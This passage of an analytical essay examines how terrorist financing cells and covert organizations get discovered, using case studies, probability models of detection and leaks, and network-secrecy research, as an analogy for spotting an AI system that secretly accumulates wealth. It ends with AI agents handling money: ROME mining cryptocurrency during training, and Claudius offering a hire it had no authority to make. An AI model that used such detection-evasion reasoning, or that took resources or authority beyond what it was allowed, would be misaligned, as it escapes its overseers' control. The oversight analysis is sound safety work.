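- the Hofstad Group, one of whose members murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004
- the Stockholm suicide bomber of 2010

That leaves out Reid and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, the "underwear bomber" of 2009, even though both boarded an airliner and tried to set off a bomb. But the ten self-financed cells must include at least two whose bombs also failed, most likely the men who tried to repeat the London bombings two weeks later and those who left suitcase bombs on German trains in 2006. Counting Reid and Abdulmutallab would make the comparison 10 of 19 against 6 of 19, with a p-value of about 0.32.

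Finally, whether a cell carries out its plot is an imperfect measure of whether it escaped detection. A cell may give up or run out of money without ever being noticed, and an attacker may succeed even though the police know who he is.

Oftedal argues that self-financed cells are probably harder to detect because they have no financial connections to known terrorists, and this is still plausible. But outside support usually came with other contacts too. Nine of the ten cells with support from international organizations had a member who had trained or fought abroad. Such contacts can leave evidence. For example, the leader of the Swedish cell that planned to attack a Danish newspaper in 2010 made more than 75 calls to Pakistani numbers in December of that year, and in a call that the security services intercepted, someone in Pakistan offered him money. Swedish and Danish services had been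 watching the cell for months and followed its car to Denmark, but they could have found it through the travel or the phone calls rather than the money. How much each of these adds to the risk of discovery is a separate question from whether self-financed cells succeed more often.

Nine of the 19 self-financed cells didn't carry out their plots, so financing themselves hardly made them safe. Some small plots were discovered because of what the plotters bought.

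### Cells that lived off crime

Fifteen of the 40 cells had criminal income. Oftedal found no sign that police caught these cells more often, even though crime gives police more reason to investigate than a salary does. Their plots reached the attack stage as often as those of the other cells. She doesn't publish the counts behind this finding, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

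Mohammed Merah, who shot dead seven people in and around Toulouse in March 2012, had at least 18 convictions. Intelligence and police sources say he made €40,000 carrying drugs between Spain and France. He spent about €10,000 on weapons, used only two of them in the attacks, and still had money left. During the siege of his flat, he told police negotiators that al-Qaeda had offered to pay for his attacks and that he had refused because it was "easy to get money in France". This is only his own account, but Oftedal found no sign of outside funding.

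French security services had noticed Merah's extremist ties as early as October 2006. According to a European Parliament report that Oftedal cites, they didn't watch him closely because they thought his mix of crime and militancy was too peculiar to be a threat. His crimes seem to have hidden his purpose, much as the used cars hid the drug money in Lebanon.

Most cells had no income from crime, and Oftedal thinks a lack of opportunity explains this better than religious objections do. Profitable crime takes contacts and experience, which Merah had and the doctors lacked.

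### The evidence since 2013

The trend towards self-financing was not steady. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, a later study by Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, found that funding patterns had stayed fairly stable but that more plots were receiving money from abroad. At the time, the Islamic State controlled territory in Iraq and Syria and had plenty of money and thousands of European members. The share of self-financed cells therefore probably depends a good deal on whether a large organization can and will pay for attacks. Nesser and colleagues predicted that if the Islamic State kept losing ground, small attacks by individuals would become even more frequent.

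FATF's 2025 report is broadly consistent with that prediction. It says attacks by individuals in Europe and North America increased markedly between 2014 and 2023, and that many of the attackers acted independently of any group. As the Islamic State declined in Iraq and Syria, it became less able to send attackers abroad and concentrated on propaganda. Many governments now treat small cells and lone attackers at home as their main counterterrorism concern. But organizations still pay for attacks. FATF says an Islamic State office called Maktab al-Siddiq was the main financial facilitator of recent attacks by the group's Afghan-based branch, which reportedly sent money to the Moscow attackers.

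European officials worried that banks could contribute little. The European Commission commissioned RUSI, a British defense think tank, to study how people who act on their own initiative pay for attacks and how financial controls should change. Its researchers reviewed 106 successful and disrupted attacks in Europe between January 2015 and November 2020 and interviewed 37 experts. Oftedal's sample had 49 plots over twenty years, but the two studies used different inclusion rules, so the difference is weak evidence that plots became more frequent.

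FATF says that self-funded individuals have carried out the vast majority of recent racially motivated attacks, though it gives no count. The cheapest attacks may involve no financing to detect. Lone attackers often act spontaneously and use something they already own, such as a car. Choudhry had to buy her knives, which cost £2, but an attacker who uses the family car makes no purchase that a bank or shop could report.

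The finances of groups that promote racist ideologies are much more visible. Where these groups are legal, they can raise money openly from concerts, rallies, membership fees and online sales of music and merchandise. Authorities can therefore know a lot about how such a group pays for its events and training camps while knowing nothing about the person who listens to its music and later attacks a place of worship.

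## Small plots found through what they bought

A plotter whose income looks ordinary to his bank usually still has to buy materials for an attack, and the seller may understand the purchase better than the bank does. In Texas in 2011, a chemical supplier and a freight company exposed a student whom, as far as the public record shows, no agency was watching. In London in 2004, storage staff reported a stockpile belonging to men whom MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was already following. In Norway, customs officers gave Anders Breivik's name to the security service months before he killed 77 people, but the service did not look into him.

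### A student's order in Texas

Khalid Aldawsari came to the United States from Saudi Arabia on a student visa in 2008 and later studied at a college near Lubbock. He bought two chemicals for a bomb in December 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012). The department mentions no report about either sale. He then used a scientific supplier's website to order another chemical, which has legitimate uses but can also go into an explosive.

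He had this order sent to a freight company, Con-way. On January 30, 2011, he phoned its Lubbock terminal and asked the staff to hold the package for him to collect. The call made them suspicious, according to FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*, which draws on the FBI's complaint. Michigan Public's *Michigan-based company's security training leads to arrest of terror suspect* (2011) reported that Con-way had trained its employees to spot odd shipments. The company told Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that the shipment appeared to be for a use "not consistent with known commercial application of the product". It sent the package back and called the police.

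The supplier reported the order to the FBI on February 1. Aldawsari later told the supplier, falsely, that he was connected with a university and wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research". The questions about his order frustrated him, so he cancelled it and ordered from another company. If the supplier had refused the sale without reporting it, he would probably have kept trying until he found a less careful seller.

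According to CBS News' *Texas bomb plot*, he had given his real name and contact numbers, which made him easy to find. FBI agents arrested him 22 days after the supplier's report, on February 23, as The Independent's *Saudi man charged with US bomb attempt* recorded. A court convicted him in June 2012, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

Aldawsari explained in his journal how he paid for all this. He had sought a particular scholarship partly because the money would help him prepare for jihad. A bank could have seen a student receive a scholarship and pay a science supplier, which would hardly look suspicious.

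The US attorney, Sarah Saldaña, said that Aldawsari "may well have gone undetected" without the private citizens who reported him. She was thanking them, and the FBI may have had leads it kept quiet. But the Justice Department's account mentions no other leads, even though Aldawsari had written on a blog about his wish for martyrdom. On this evidence, a financial transaction triggered the investigation, although no bank recognized the purchase as suspicious.

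### A storage unit in London

The London fertilizer plot is weaker evidence because MI5 had found the plotters before anyone reported the fertilizer. This order of events comes from *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a review by the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians who had access to secret files.

In early 2003, MI5 learned that a man from Luton was running a network that gave al-Qaeda money and logistical help. It opened an investigation called Operation Crevice, and in late January 2004 it identified Omar Khyam as a courier for the network. In early February it received intelligence, still secret, about a bomb plot, probably against Britain. Khyam became one of MI5's top targets.

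On February 20, staff at a storage depot called the police anti-terrorist hotline because they were suspicious of fertilizer that someone had been storing there since November 11, 2003. The committee doesn't explain why they were suspicious, but presumably most people who buy fertilizer in bulk keep it on the land where they plan to use it. Police visited the depot the same day, and what they found confirmed intelligence they already had. Surveillance officers also watched an electronics expert from Canada advise Khyam on remote detonators that day.

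MI5 replaced the fertilizer with a harmless substance and kept listening. Police arrested the core suspects between March 29 and April 1, and a jury convicted five men in April 2007.

The depot's call certainly told MI5 where the fertilizer was. MI5 made it harmless, which let it gather evidence for another five weeks, although it couldn't be sure that the men had no other stock. The committee described the call as "crucial in saving many lives". This may be too generous, since MI5 already had Khyam under heavy surveillance. Outsiders can't tell whether MI5 would have found the fertilizer without help, because the earlier intelligence is secret.

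The fertilizer had also been in the depot for 101 days when the staff called. That would have been long enough to carry out an attack, and an isolated group with the same stockpile might have done so before the call.

Surveillance of Khyam recorded meetings with Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, who bombed London in July 2005. MI5 concentrated on the people it knew to be planning an attack, and new plots then kept it from returning to the others. It had come across members of the self-financed 2005 cell because they met Khyam, while their purchases had attracted no comparable attention.

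### The customs list in Norway

According to Reimer and Redhead's *A New Normal* (2021), the RUSI study of attacks in Europe, Breivik paid for his preparations from savings, some of which came from selling fake diplomas online. When he attacked on July 22, 2011, with a bomb in Oslo and guns on the island of Utøya, his name had been on a list at PST, Norway's police security service, for at least four months.

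The list came from Global Shield, an American initiative that monitors trade in bomb-making materials. After it took effect, Norwegian customs officers searched the currency register, which records payments abroad, for people who had paid a Polish company that sold chemicals on the program's watchlist. Breivik was one of them. A question from a committee of Norway's parliament to the finance ministry describes the search. He had paid 120 kroner, about $22, for a product that officials did not identify, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Norway police looked into terror suspect's chemical purchase from Poland*.

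Accounts differ on when PST received his name. The parliamentary question gives December 3, 2010. CP24's *Norwegian killer was flagged in bomb operation* cites a customs official, Geir Høiseth, who said March 2011. In SBS's *Police probed Breivik in March*, Janne Kristiansen, who led PST, also said March and that the list had 50 to 60 names. Customs may have sent the information more than once.

Kristiansen first said the purchase was too minor to follow up. In October 2011 she told the Justice Ministry, more broadly, that tips from Global Shield about private chemical imports were not a priority. The law on registering people was also in dispute, but PST's information chief conceded that the agency could use such tips for up to four months without declaring why it needed them (Berglund 2011, Views and News from Norway).

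The government appointed a commission, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), to draw lessons from the attacks. Reuters' *Commission on attacks says authorities failed the people on Utoeya* gave the chemical tip as an example of a missed opportunity to stop Breivik. According to Views and News from Norway (2012), the commission found that many lives could have been saved if intelligence officers had paid more attention to tips, and also if police had communicated better and the government buildings in Oslo had been more secure.

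Nobody knows what a visit to Breivik would have found. Each person on the list was a private customer of a chemical company, and a $22 purchase is a weak reason to investigate anyone. But the list had only 60 names, whereas MI5 set out to check more than 4,000 telephone contacts after the Crevice arrests. At least one of the 60 turned out to be preparing a mass murder. That is a far higher rate than a bank could expect from its alerts, though similar lists in other countries may have contained no plotters.

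### Why a seller can notice what a bank misses

A bank judges a payment by the customer, but a supplier can also compare an order with those of its other customers. Most customers for an industrial chemical presumably have it delivered to a laboratory, school or factory, so a private buyer who wanted to collect it from a freight terminal stood out even though the payment was ordinary.

Banks usually can't see what a customer bought. Reimer and Redhead explain that monitoring software may not be set up to distinguish between a payment to Amazon and the item bought there, and in these cases the item usually matters more.

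Customs officers in Norway found the right name in payment records only because they started with a suspect seller and looked up who had paid it. Software that searched for strange payments would probably not have picked out one of 120 kroner. Starting with the seller could also work for other goods with few sellers, perhaps including the compute that a wealth-accumulating AI would have to buy.

The seller has no such advantage when both the item and the payment are ordinary. The main weapon was a knife or other edged weapon in 41 of Reimer and Redhead's 106 cases, and a bomb in 21. The attackers at Westminster and London Bridge in 2017 bought knives from large supermarkets. Khalid Ali, whom police arrested in London that April before he could attack, had bought a potato masher and other utensils with his knives to make the purchase look domestic.

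Large online shops have detailed records of what people buy, but their customers are so varied that few orders look odd. Salman and Hashem Abedi, the brothers who prepared the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, opened an Amazon account in a false name to buy one ingredient. They also asked friends and relatives to order parts, which they said were for a car or a generator in Libya. As with the Doctor Cell's cars, each person saw only a small part of the preparations.

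Depot staff reported Khyam's fertilizer, but staff apparently noticed nothing wrong with the storage unit full of chemicals that Asad Bhatti, a financial analyst from Surrey, kept less than eight miles from his home. Bhatti was making explosives and testing them in his garden, according to ProtectUK, a British police website. Police learned of him after repair staff noticed suspicious files on his laptop. Red Lion Chambers' *Emma Gargitter successful in prosecution at the Old Bailey* (2023) describes how they found the unit only afterwards.

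### The argument of "A New Normal"

Reimer and Redhead think officials are too quick to rule out tracing the finances of lone attackers and small cells. They call these people *self-activating terrorists*, meaning that they largely control the start, planning and execution of their own attacks, even if they have links to wider extremist circles. Many of the officials Reimer and Redhead interviewed assumed that such attackers leave no financial trail worth following. Reimer and Redhead argue that more ambitious attacks take more preparation, and so more purchases and payments. Even attackers who prefer cash tend to use cards and online accounts for some things.

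They have good examples of such traces. Mohamed M., who planted a bomb in Lyon in May 2019, paid for components on Amazon with a credit card. Salman Abedi reportedly used his own debit card on several of his last shopping trips. Other attackers changed their financial behavior shortly before they struck, which the study calls "burst activity":

- Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel, who drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in 2016, made four cash withdrawals of about €2,000 each. A few days before the attack he was €200 overdrawn.
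- Amedy Coulibaly, who carried out shootings in the Paris region in 2015, applied for several loans and obtained €6,000 with forged documents. He waived his right to cancel so that the money would arrive in eight days instead of 14.
- Abdullah al-Hamahmy, who attacked police at the Louvre with a machete in 2017, reportedly sent a total of €5,000 to a fellow Egyptian in Poland.

All of these men carried out their attacks. Evidence existed beforehand, but investigators recognized what it meant only afterward. Like Choudhry's and Khan's debts, such signs are also too common to identify an attacker on their own.

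The plots in the study that police stopped would be a better test, but Reimer and Redhead don't count how many came to light through a payment or a purchase. Their closest example is Anwar Driouich, a far-right extremist from Middlesbrough, whom police arrested in August 2019 after he ordered an explosive ingredient from an online supplier. They don't say who alerted police, so the order may have led police to him or may have been only part of the evidence.

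Their interviews support the skeptics more, at least on banks. A former senior British police officer had "never" seen a suspicious activity report lead to a terrorist financing investigation, and Swedish and Dutch officials took a similar view. Usually only 1 to 2 percent of these reports form the basis of an investigation into any crime. As in the London bombings case, banks have been more useful after attacks. A Dutch official said financial intelligence helped locate the suspect in the March 2019 Utrecht tram shooting.

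Reimer and Redhead acknowledge most of this. They argue that financial information could help prevent attacks if banks could pass it on faster and agencies combined it with other intelligence. France has gone further than most countries in this direction. Since 2015 its financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, has directly monitored the finances of people in an Interior Ministry database of known terrorists, criminals and suspects. This financial tracing might reveal that a known extremist had begun to prepare an attack, but it would not find someone like Aldawsari unless another source had already supplied his name.

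The study's proposals about sellers fit the Texas case better. Reimer and Redhead suggest a list of high-risk items to help sellers decide whether to complete a sale, with identity checks or cash limits for a few of them. They also want the European Commission to consider whether some shops should report suspicious purchases, either voluntarily or by law. They concede that retail records are not strictly a matter of terrorist financing. Much of the disagreement with the skeptics therefore depends on whether "financial intelligence" includes what someone bought or only how they paid.

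More reporting by shops would also give the police more reports to read. The Dutch financial intelligence unit received nearly 2.5 million reports in 2019, too many to examine most of them closely. A supplier who telephones the FBI about one strange order tells it why the order seems suspicious as well as who placed it. If the law required every shop to report every sale of a listed item, police would get something closer to the Norwegian customs list, and PST did not follow up even the 60 names on that list.

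## How size, duration and connections change the chance of discovery

The well-known cases tend to combine size with long life, but a simple formula can separate the two. A *link* here means any connection that an outsider might notice, such as a phone call between two members, a frontman's name on an account or an order to a supplier. Suppose that investigators discover each link at a rate of h per year, that every link carries the same risk, and that finding one makes the others no easier to find. If a structure has L links and lasts T years, the chance that investigators find it is

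1 − exp(−hLT)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. One link stays hidden for T years with probability exp(−hT). The structure stays hidden only if all L links do, so these probabilities multiply to give exp(−hLT). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one link comes to light.

The figures below are invented, with h set at 2 percent a year. Multiplying links by years gives *link-years*, which measure how much there was to notice and how long it could be noticed.

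| Structure | Links | Years | Link-years | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| Small cell that lasts | 4 | 8 | 32 | 47% |
| Large organization, early on | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 39% |
| Large organization that lasts | 50 | 8 | 400 | 99.97% |

Size and duration are interchangeable in this formula. A tiny cell that lasts eight years runs about the same risk of discovery as an organization with 50 links does in its first six months. The formula doesn't include the amount of money.

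### Splitting an organization into cells

Suppose the large organization divides its 50 links into ten unconnected cells of five links each. Together they still accumulate 400 link-years, so investigators will almost certainly find at least one cell. But each cell accumulates only 40 link-years and has a 45 percent chance of staying hidden for eight years. On average, about 4.5 of the ten cells stay hidden, and the chance that investigators find all ten is about 0.3 percent.

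This advantage depends on the cells having nothing in common. If finding one cell exposes the rest, the whole group survives only if nobody notices any of its 50 links. The chance of that is 0.03 percent, the same as before the split. Most real groups fall in between, with cells that share a courier, a bank or a bookkeeper. The next table adds an invented chance that finding one cell exposes all the others.

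| Chance that a discovered cell exposes the rest | Cells expected to survive, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.003 |

Even a one-in-ten chance reduces the expected number of survivors by 40 percent. Hamas's companies looked unrelated, but a single set of ledgers listed them. Copies of one AI system might have a similar weakness if they all behaved in the same recognizable way.

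### What the real rates might be

The 2 percent figure is probably much too low for terrorist plots in the United States. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used indictments to date 30 plots and estimate how long plots last before an attack or an arrest. *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots*, a notice of a talk he gave, published by the Stanford research center CISAC, gives an average of nine months, with 95 percent of plots lasting between one and 25 months. On those estimates, about three plots were in progress at any time after September 11, 2001.

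*Modeling terrorism* (IIASA, 2014) reports that the detection rate in Kaplan's model is 80 percent, and that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise it to 89 percent. Both figures fit a simple model in which each plot ends in discovery or attack, whichever comes first. If discovery runs four times as fast as attack, agents discover four plots in five. With twice as many agents, discovery runs eight times as fast as attack, and they discover eight plots in nine, or 89 percent.

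If 80 percent of plots are detected and plots last nine months on average, the detection rate is slightly more than one per plot per year. For a cell with four links, that is about 27 percent per link per year, roughly thirteen times the invented rate. At 27 percent, investigators would have a 41 percent chance of finding the small cell within six months. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two short accounts of Kaplan's work, and his data may omit plots that people quietly abandoned. Still, when police are actively looking for small cells, those cells may be much less safe than the first table implies.

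Kaplan's earlier article, *Terror Queues*, also helps explain why the discovery rate changes. It treats plots as customers and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. An agent working on a known plot can't look for new ones, so each plot the authorities find makes the others a little less likely to be found. MI5 had this problem when work on the London fertilizer plot and later plots kept it from pursuing Mohammad Sidique Khan.

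### Grimes's model of leaks

David Robert Grimes, then at Oxford, used nearly the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy can last before one of its own members gives it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would involve too many people to stay secret. His chance of exposure after t years is

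1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. When pN is small, φ is almost equal to pN, and the formula becomes 1 − exp(−pNt), the same as the one above with people instead of links. Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula gives even a conspiracy of a billion people a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, but this flaw makes no difference for a group of fifty.

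Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

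He used the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators. At that rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for five years with about 2,500 members, for ten years with 1,257, or for a century with 125.

Most terrorist financing structures are far smaller than these limits. Fifty people keeping a secret for eight years would have a 0.16 percent chance of exposure at Grimes's lowest rate and about 9 percent at his highest. The invented organization had a 99.97 percent chance because the formula at the start of this section covers every way a link can be discovered, while Grimes left out discovery by outsiders. For example, he would not count the FBI's wiretaps on the Holy Land Foundation's leaders as a leak.

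Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mathematical error in the original paper in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. When the number of conspirators changed over time, Grimes had multiplied the current year's risk by the number of years that had passed. In one of his examples, a group of 5,000 conspirators halved every ten years. The chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell, although an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk year by year instead, and the chance in the same example levels off at about 30 percent. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

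The correction matters for organizations that grow. One that adds links steadily, from none to 50 over eight years, accumulates 200 link-years, not the 400 it would accumulate with 50 links throughout. At a 2 percent chance of discovery per link-year, its overall chance of discovery is still 98 percent.

Critics have found the estimate of p less convincing than the formula. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the numbers of people who knew were guesswork. He wrote that the PRISM figure counts the NSA's whole staff, though only hundreds or even tens of people might have known. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added that the three scandals are too different to share a rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals. He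 also cited the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, although all worked inside the institutions.

Robbins and Hagen both objected that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which would make p too high. Grimes accepted that this was possible but thought his other choices more than offset it. He may be right, since counting everyone at the NSA lowers p. But nobody can measure either error, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

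Following the philosopher David Coady, Hagen argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and this applies to attack cells. The London bombers' finances became public within a year of the attack, which made no difference to their plan. A financing organization, however, has to stay hidden for as long as it wants to keep paying people.

### Staying secret and getting things done

The obvious way for a group to lower its risk of discovery is to have fewer links, but this can make communication less efficient. In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2008) looked for the pattern of links that best combines secrecy with efficient communication. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), they scored each network on both and multiplied the scores.

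A group of ten people has 45 links if they all talk to one another, but nine if everyone talks only to one central person (a *star*). Suppose police catch one member at random and have a certain chance of discovering each of that member's contacts. Secrecy is the average share of the group that police still don't know about, and efficiency is 1 divided by the average number of steps a message takes between two members.

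| Chance that a contact comes to light | All talk to all: secrecy × efficiency | Star: secrecy × efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 × 1.00 = 0.81 | 0.88 × 0.56 = 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.18 × 1.00 = 0.18 | 0.76 × 0.56 = 0.42 |

When police rarely trace contacts, a group does better if all its members talk to each other, but when police usually trace them, it does better as a star, with everyone communicating through one central person. Lindelauf and colleagues reached the same two results when they assumed every member was equally likely to be exposed. But the person at the center of a star is usually the easiest to notice. When the researchers let the risk depend on a member's position, the best networks looked more like groups of cells.

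How long a group plans to wait before acting also seems to affect its design. *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster*, a 2007 paper, summarizes a study in which Morselli compared security and efficiency in the September 11 network and suggested that groups with longer to wait adopt more secure structures. If so, L and h both depend on T. An organization that expects to last for years may take precautions that a cell planning for next month would not, and the formula will exaggerate the organization's risk of discovery.

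Secrecy also limits growth. *Localism as Secrecy* (2020), a study of Islamic State recruitment, argues that when governments force a group to operate in secret, it falls back on small cells that recruit fewer people in fewer places. It describes this as a good outcome, although such cells are harder to disrupt and can still carry out one-off attacks.

Real groups don't follow these designs closely. Nick Crossley writes in a magazine for security researchers that scholars at first expected covert networks to adopt particular structures to avoid arrest, but later studies found that the networks vary a good deal depending on their circumstances and how they stay secret.

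### Why organizations keep records

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote a letter reprimanding an explosives expert over travel expenses. The man had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and never gave the accountant a voucher. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, use the letter to introduce the question of why covert groups produce paperwork that could destroy them.

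In November 1986 French police seized a cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to carry out a series of damaging raids. The next year French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the organization.

Shapiro and Siegel attribute the paperwork to the difficulty of managing people in secret. A leader who pays for an attack that fails can't easily tell whether the operative was unlucky or stole the money, and only a record of past results can help him decide. He also has few recruits to choose from, so he can't dismiss everyone who fails. Because leaders often die or go to prison, a group that relies on their memories soon loses track of whom it can trust.

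They show the effect with a game between a leader and two middlemen, one more reliable than the other. The leader gives one of them money for an attack, and the middleman decides how much to keep. If there were an endless supply of equally good middlemen, the leader could drop each one after his first failure. With only two, his best strategy can be to punish the more reliable one by giving some jobs to the other, then take him back. The threat works only if both remember what happened before, which gives the leader a reason to keep records. The game may also explain why terrorist groups employ so many unsatisfactory people.

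To see how common this was, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups, from the 1880s onwards. Fifty-seven described significant trouble between leaders and members, such as theft or disobedience, and 25 mentioned monitoring that put the group's security at risk. The true number may be higher, since few memoirists would describe routine paperwork such as expense forms.

Shapiro and Siegel also examined 109 documents that coalition forces captured in October 2007 near Sinjar, in Iraq, from al-Qaeda's successor there, the Islamic State of Iraq. Anyone who received money had to sign for it and sign again to show how it was spent. One memo told local leaders to send in all their information weekly on a flash drive and to keep none of it themselves because of the security risk. Reporting became more detailed over time. A report from late 2006 covered nearly two months under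 broad headings, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed every payment. The motive was partly political, because theft by fighters was reducing local support for the group and its leaders wanted to look honest. They warn that the documents are not a random sample and may come from unusually bureaucratic members.

In the book *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro asks whether these tools of control create weaknesses that governments can exploit. They clearly do, because a ledger gives investigators something more to find and links cells that might otherwise have nothing in common. In the second table, such links removed the advantage of splitting up.

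A self-financed cell has much less need for records. Khan paid for most of the London plot himself and Mohammed Merah spent his own drug money, so neither had to account to a distant leader. An organization that raises or moves money for others constantly hands money to people it has to supervise, and it needs records to do so.

### Why the amount matters less than it seems

A large payment is useful to investigators only if few honest customers make similar ones. Suppose a bank has 50 million customers, ten of whom are plotting an attack. Its software catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and no real system is known to be this accurate.

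The software flags 9.9 plotters on average, along with 0.1 percent of the other 49,999,990 customers, or about 50,000 innocent people. That is about 5,000 false alarms for every plotter it finds. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 percent barely changes this ratio. To get down to one false alarm per plotter, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent customer in five million.

A second check can help a great deal if it uses different information. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 50 innocent people and 9.8 plotters remain flagged, or about five false alarms for each true one. This is the best argument for combining financial records with other intelligence, as Reimer and Redhead recommend. Checking the same bank account again would help less, because whatever made an honest customer look odd the first time would probably do so again.

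Starting with fewer people also reduces false alarms. The same software applied to the 60 names on Norway's customs list would produce, on average, 0.06 false alarms. Anders Breivik was on that list because of a payment of 120 kroner, whereas $33.4 million in wires to one used-car buyer in Connecticut could look like an honest exporter's income.

A larger amount can still raise the risk indirectly. Raising and spending millions usually takes staff, accounts and suppliers, and each adds links. Breaking a large sum into small payments to avoid attention adds more. But a group that owns an apartment building through one frontman may receive more money, with fewer links, than one that collects cash at a hundred small events.

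### What the cases can test

Of the three factors, connections have the strongest support in the cases. The FBI reached the Holy Land Foundation, drug agents reached Ayman Joumaa and MI5 came across Khan by following a link from someone they were already watching. A link to a person under suspicion is therefore far more likely to lead to discovery than a link to anyone else, and the assumption that all links are equal does not hold.

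Khalid Aldawsari's case contradicts that assumption too, because a single chemical order was enough to expose him. The formula can allow for this if each link has its own rate and the sum of those rates replaces h times L. The small cell in the first table has a 4 percent chance of discovery. If it must also make one purchase that a seller would report 30 percent of the time, its chance rises to 33 percent, nearly all of it from the purchase.

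The cases do not fit a constant rate of discovery either. American officials paid far more attention to terrorist financing after September 2001 than before, and in Kaplan's model the rate would vary even without a change of policy, because it depends on how many agents are busy. The formula also leaves out the years that officials may take to act after discovery.

The known cases can't supply a value for h, since they don't include organizations that are still hidden. Kaplan could attempt an estimate for plots only because a missed plot often ends in an attack.

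To test duration separately from size, researchers would need cases like those in the two middle rows of the first table, where a small structure lasts for years and investigators find a large one almost at once. Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, who made transfers to Syria for three years, is fairly close to the small, lasting kind. None of the large organizations described here was discovered within six months of starting. Perhaps large structures always start small and are already old by the time they have fifty links.

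## How AI systems have obtained and spent money so far

There is no public record of an AI system building up significant wealth against its overseers' wishes. In the closest case, a model called ROME began mining cryptocurrency on its developers' computers during training, but the developers do not report that it earned anything. Such an AI could still exist, because one that hid its money well would be missing from the public record, as an undiscovered financing organization would be.

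Nearly all the other recorded cases are experiments or involve AI agents whose owners gave them money to use. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, with little human help. Much of the money in the experiments was simulated.

### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. One of Anthropic's Claude models, called Claudius, ran the shop. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Willison, *Project Vend*). The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

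The business did better in a second phase, which used newer models and improved tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its prompts required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It rarely lost money in a week, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic still did not give the agent a way to pay for things, so a human had to approve every purchase. But the agent could create payment links, which let customers pay it in advance.

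Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model, which would make one a poor auditor of the other.

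The agents were also easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, which American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them about the ban. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

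In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna also had a corporate card, according to Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026). Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that it also handled stock, prices and relations with suppliers. It made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates that these included candles.

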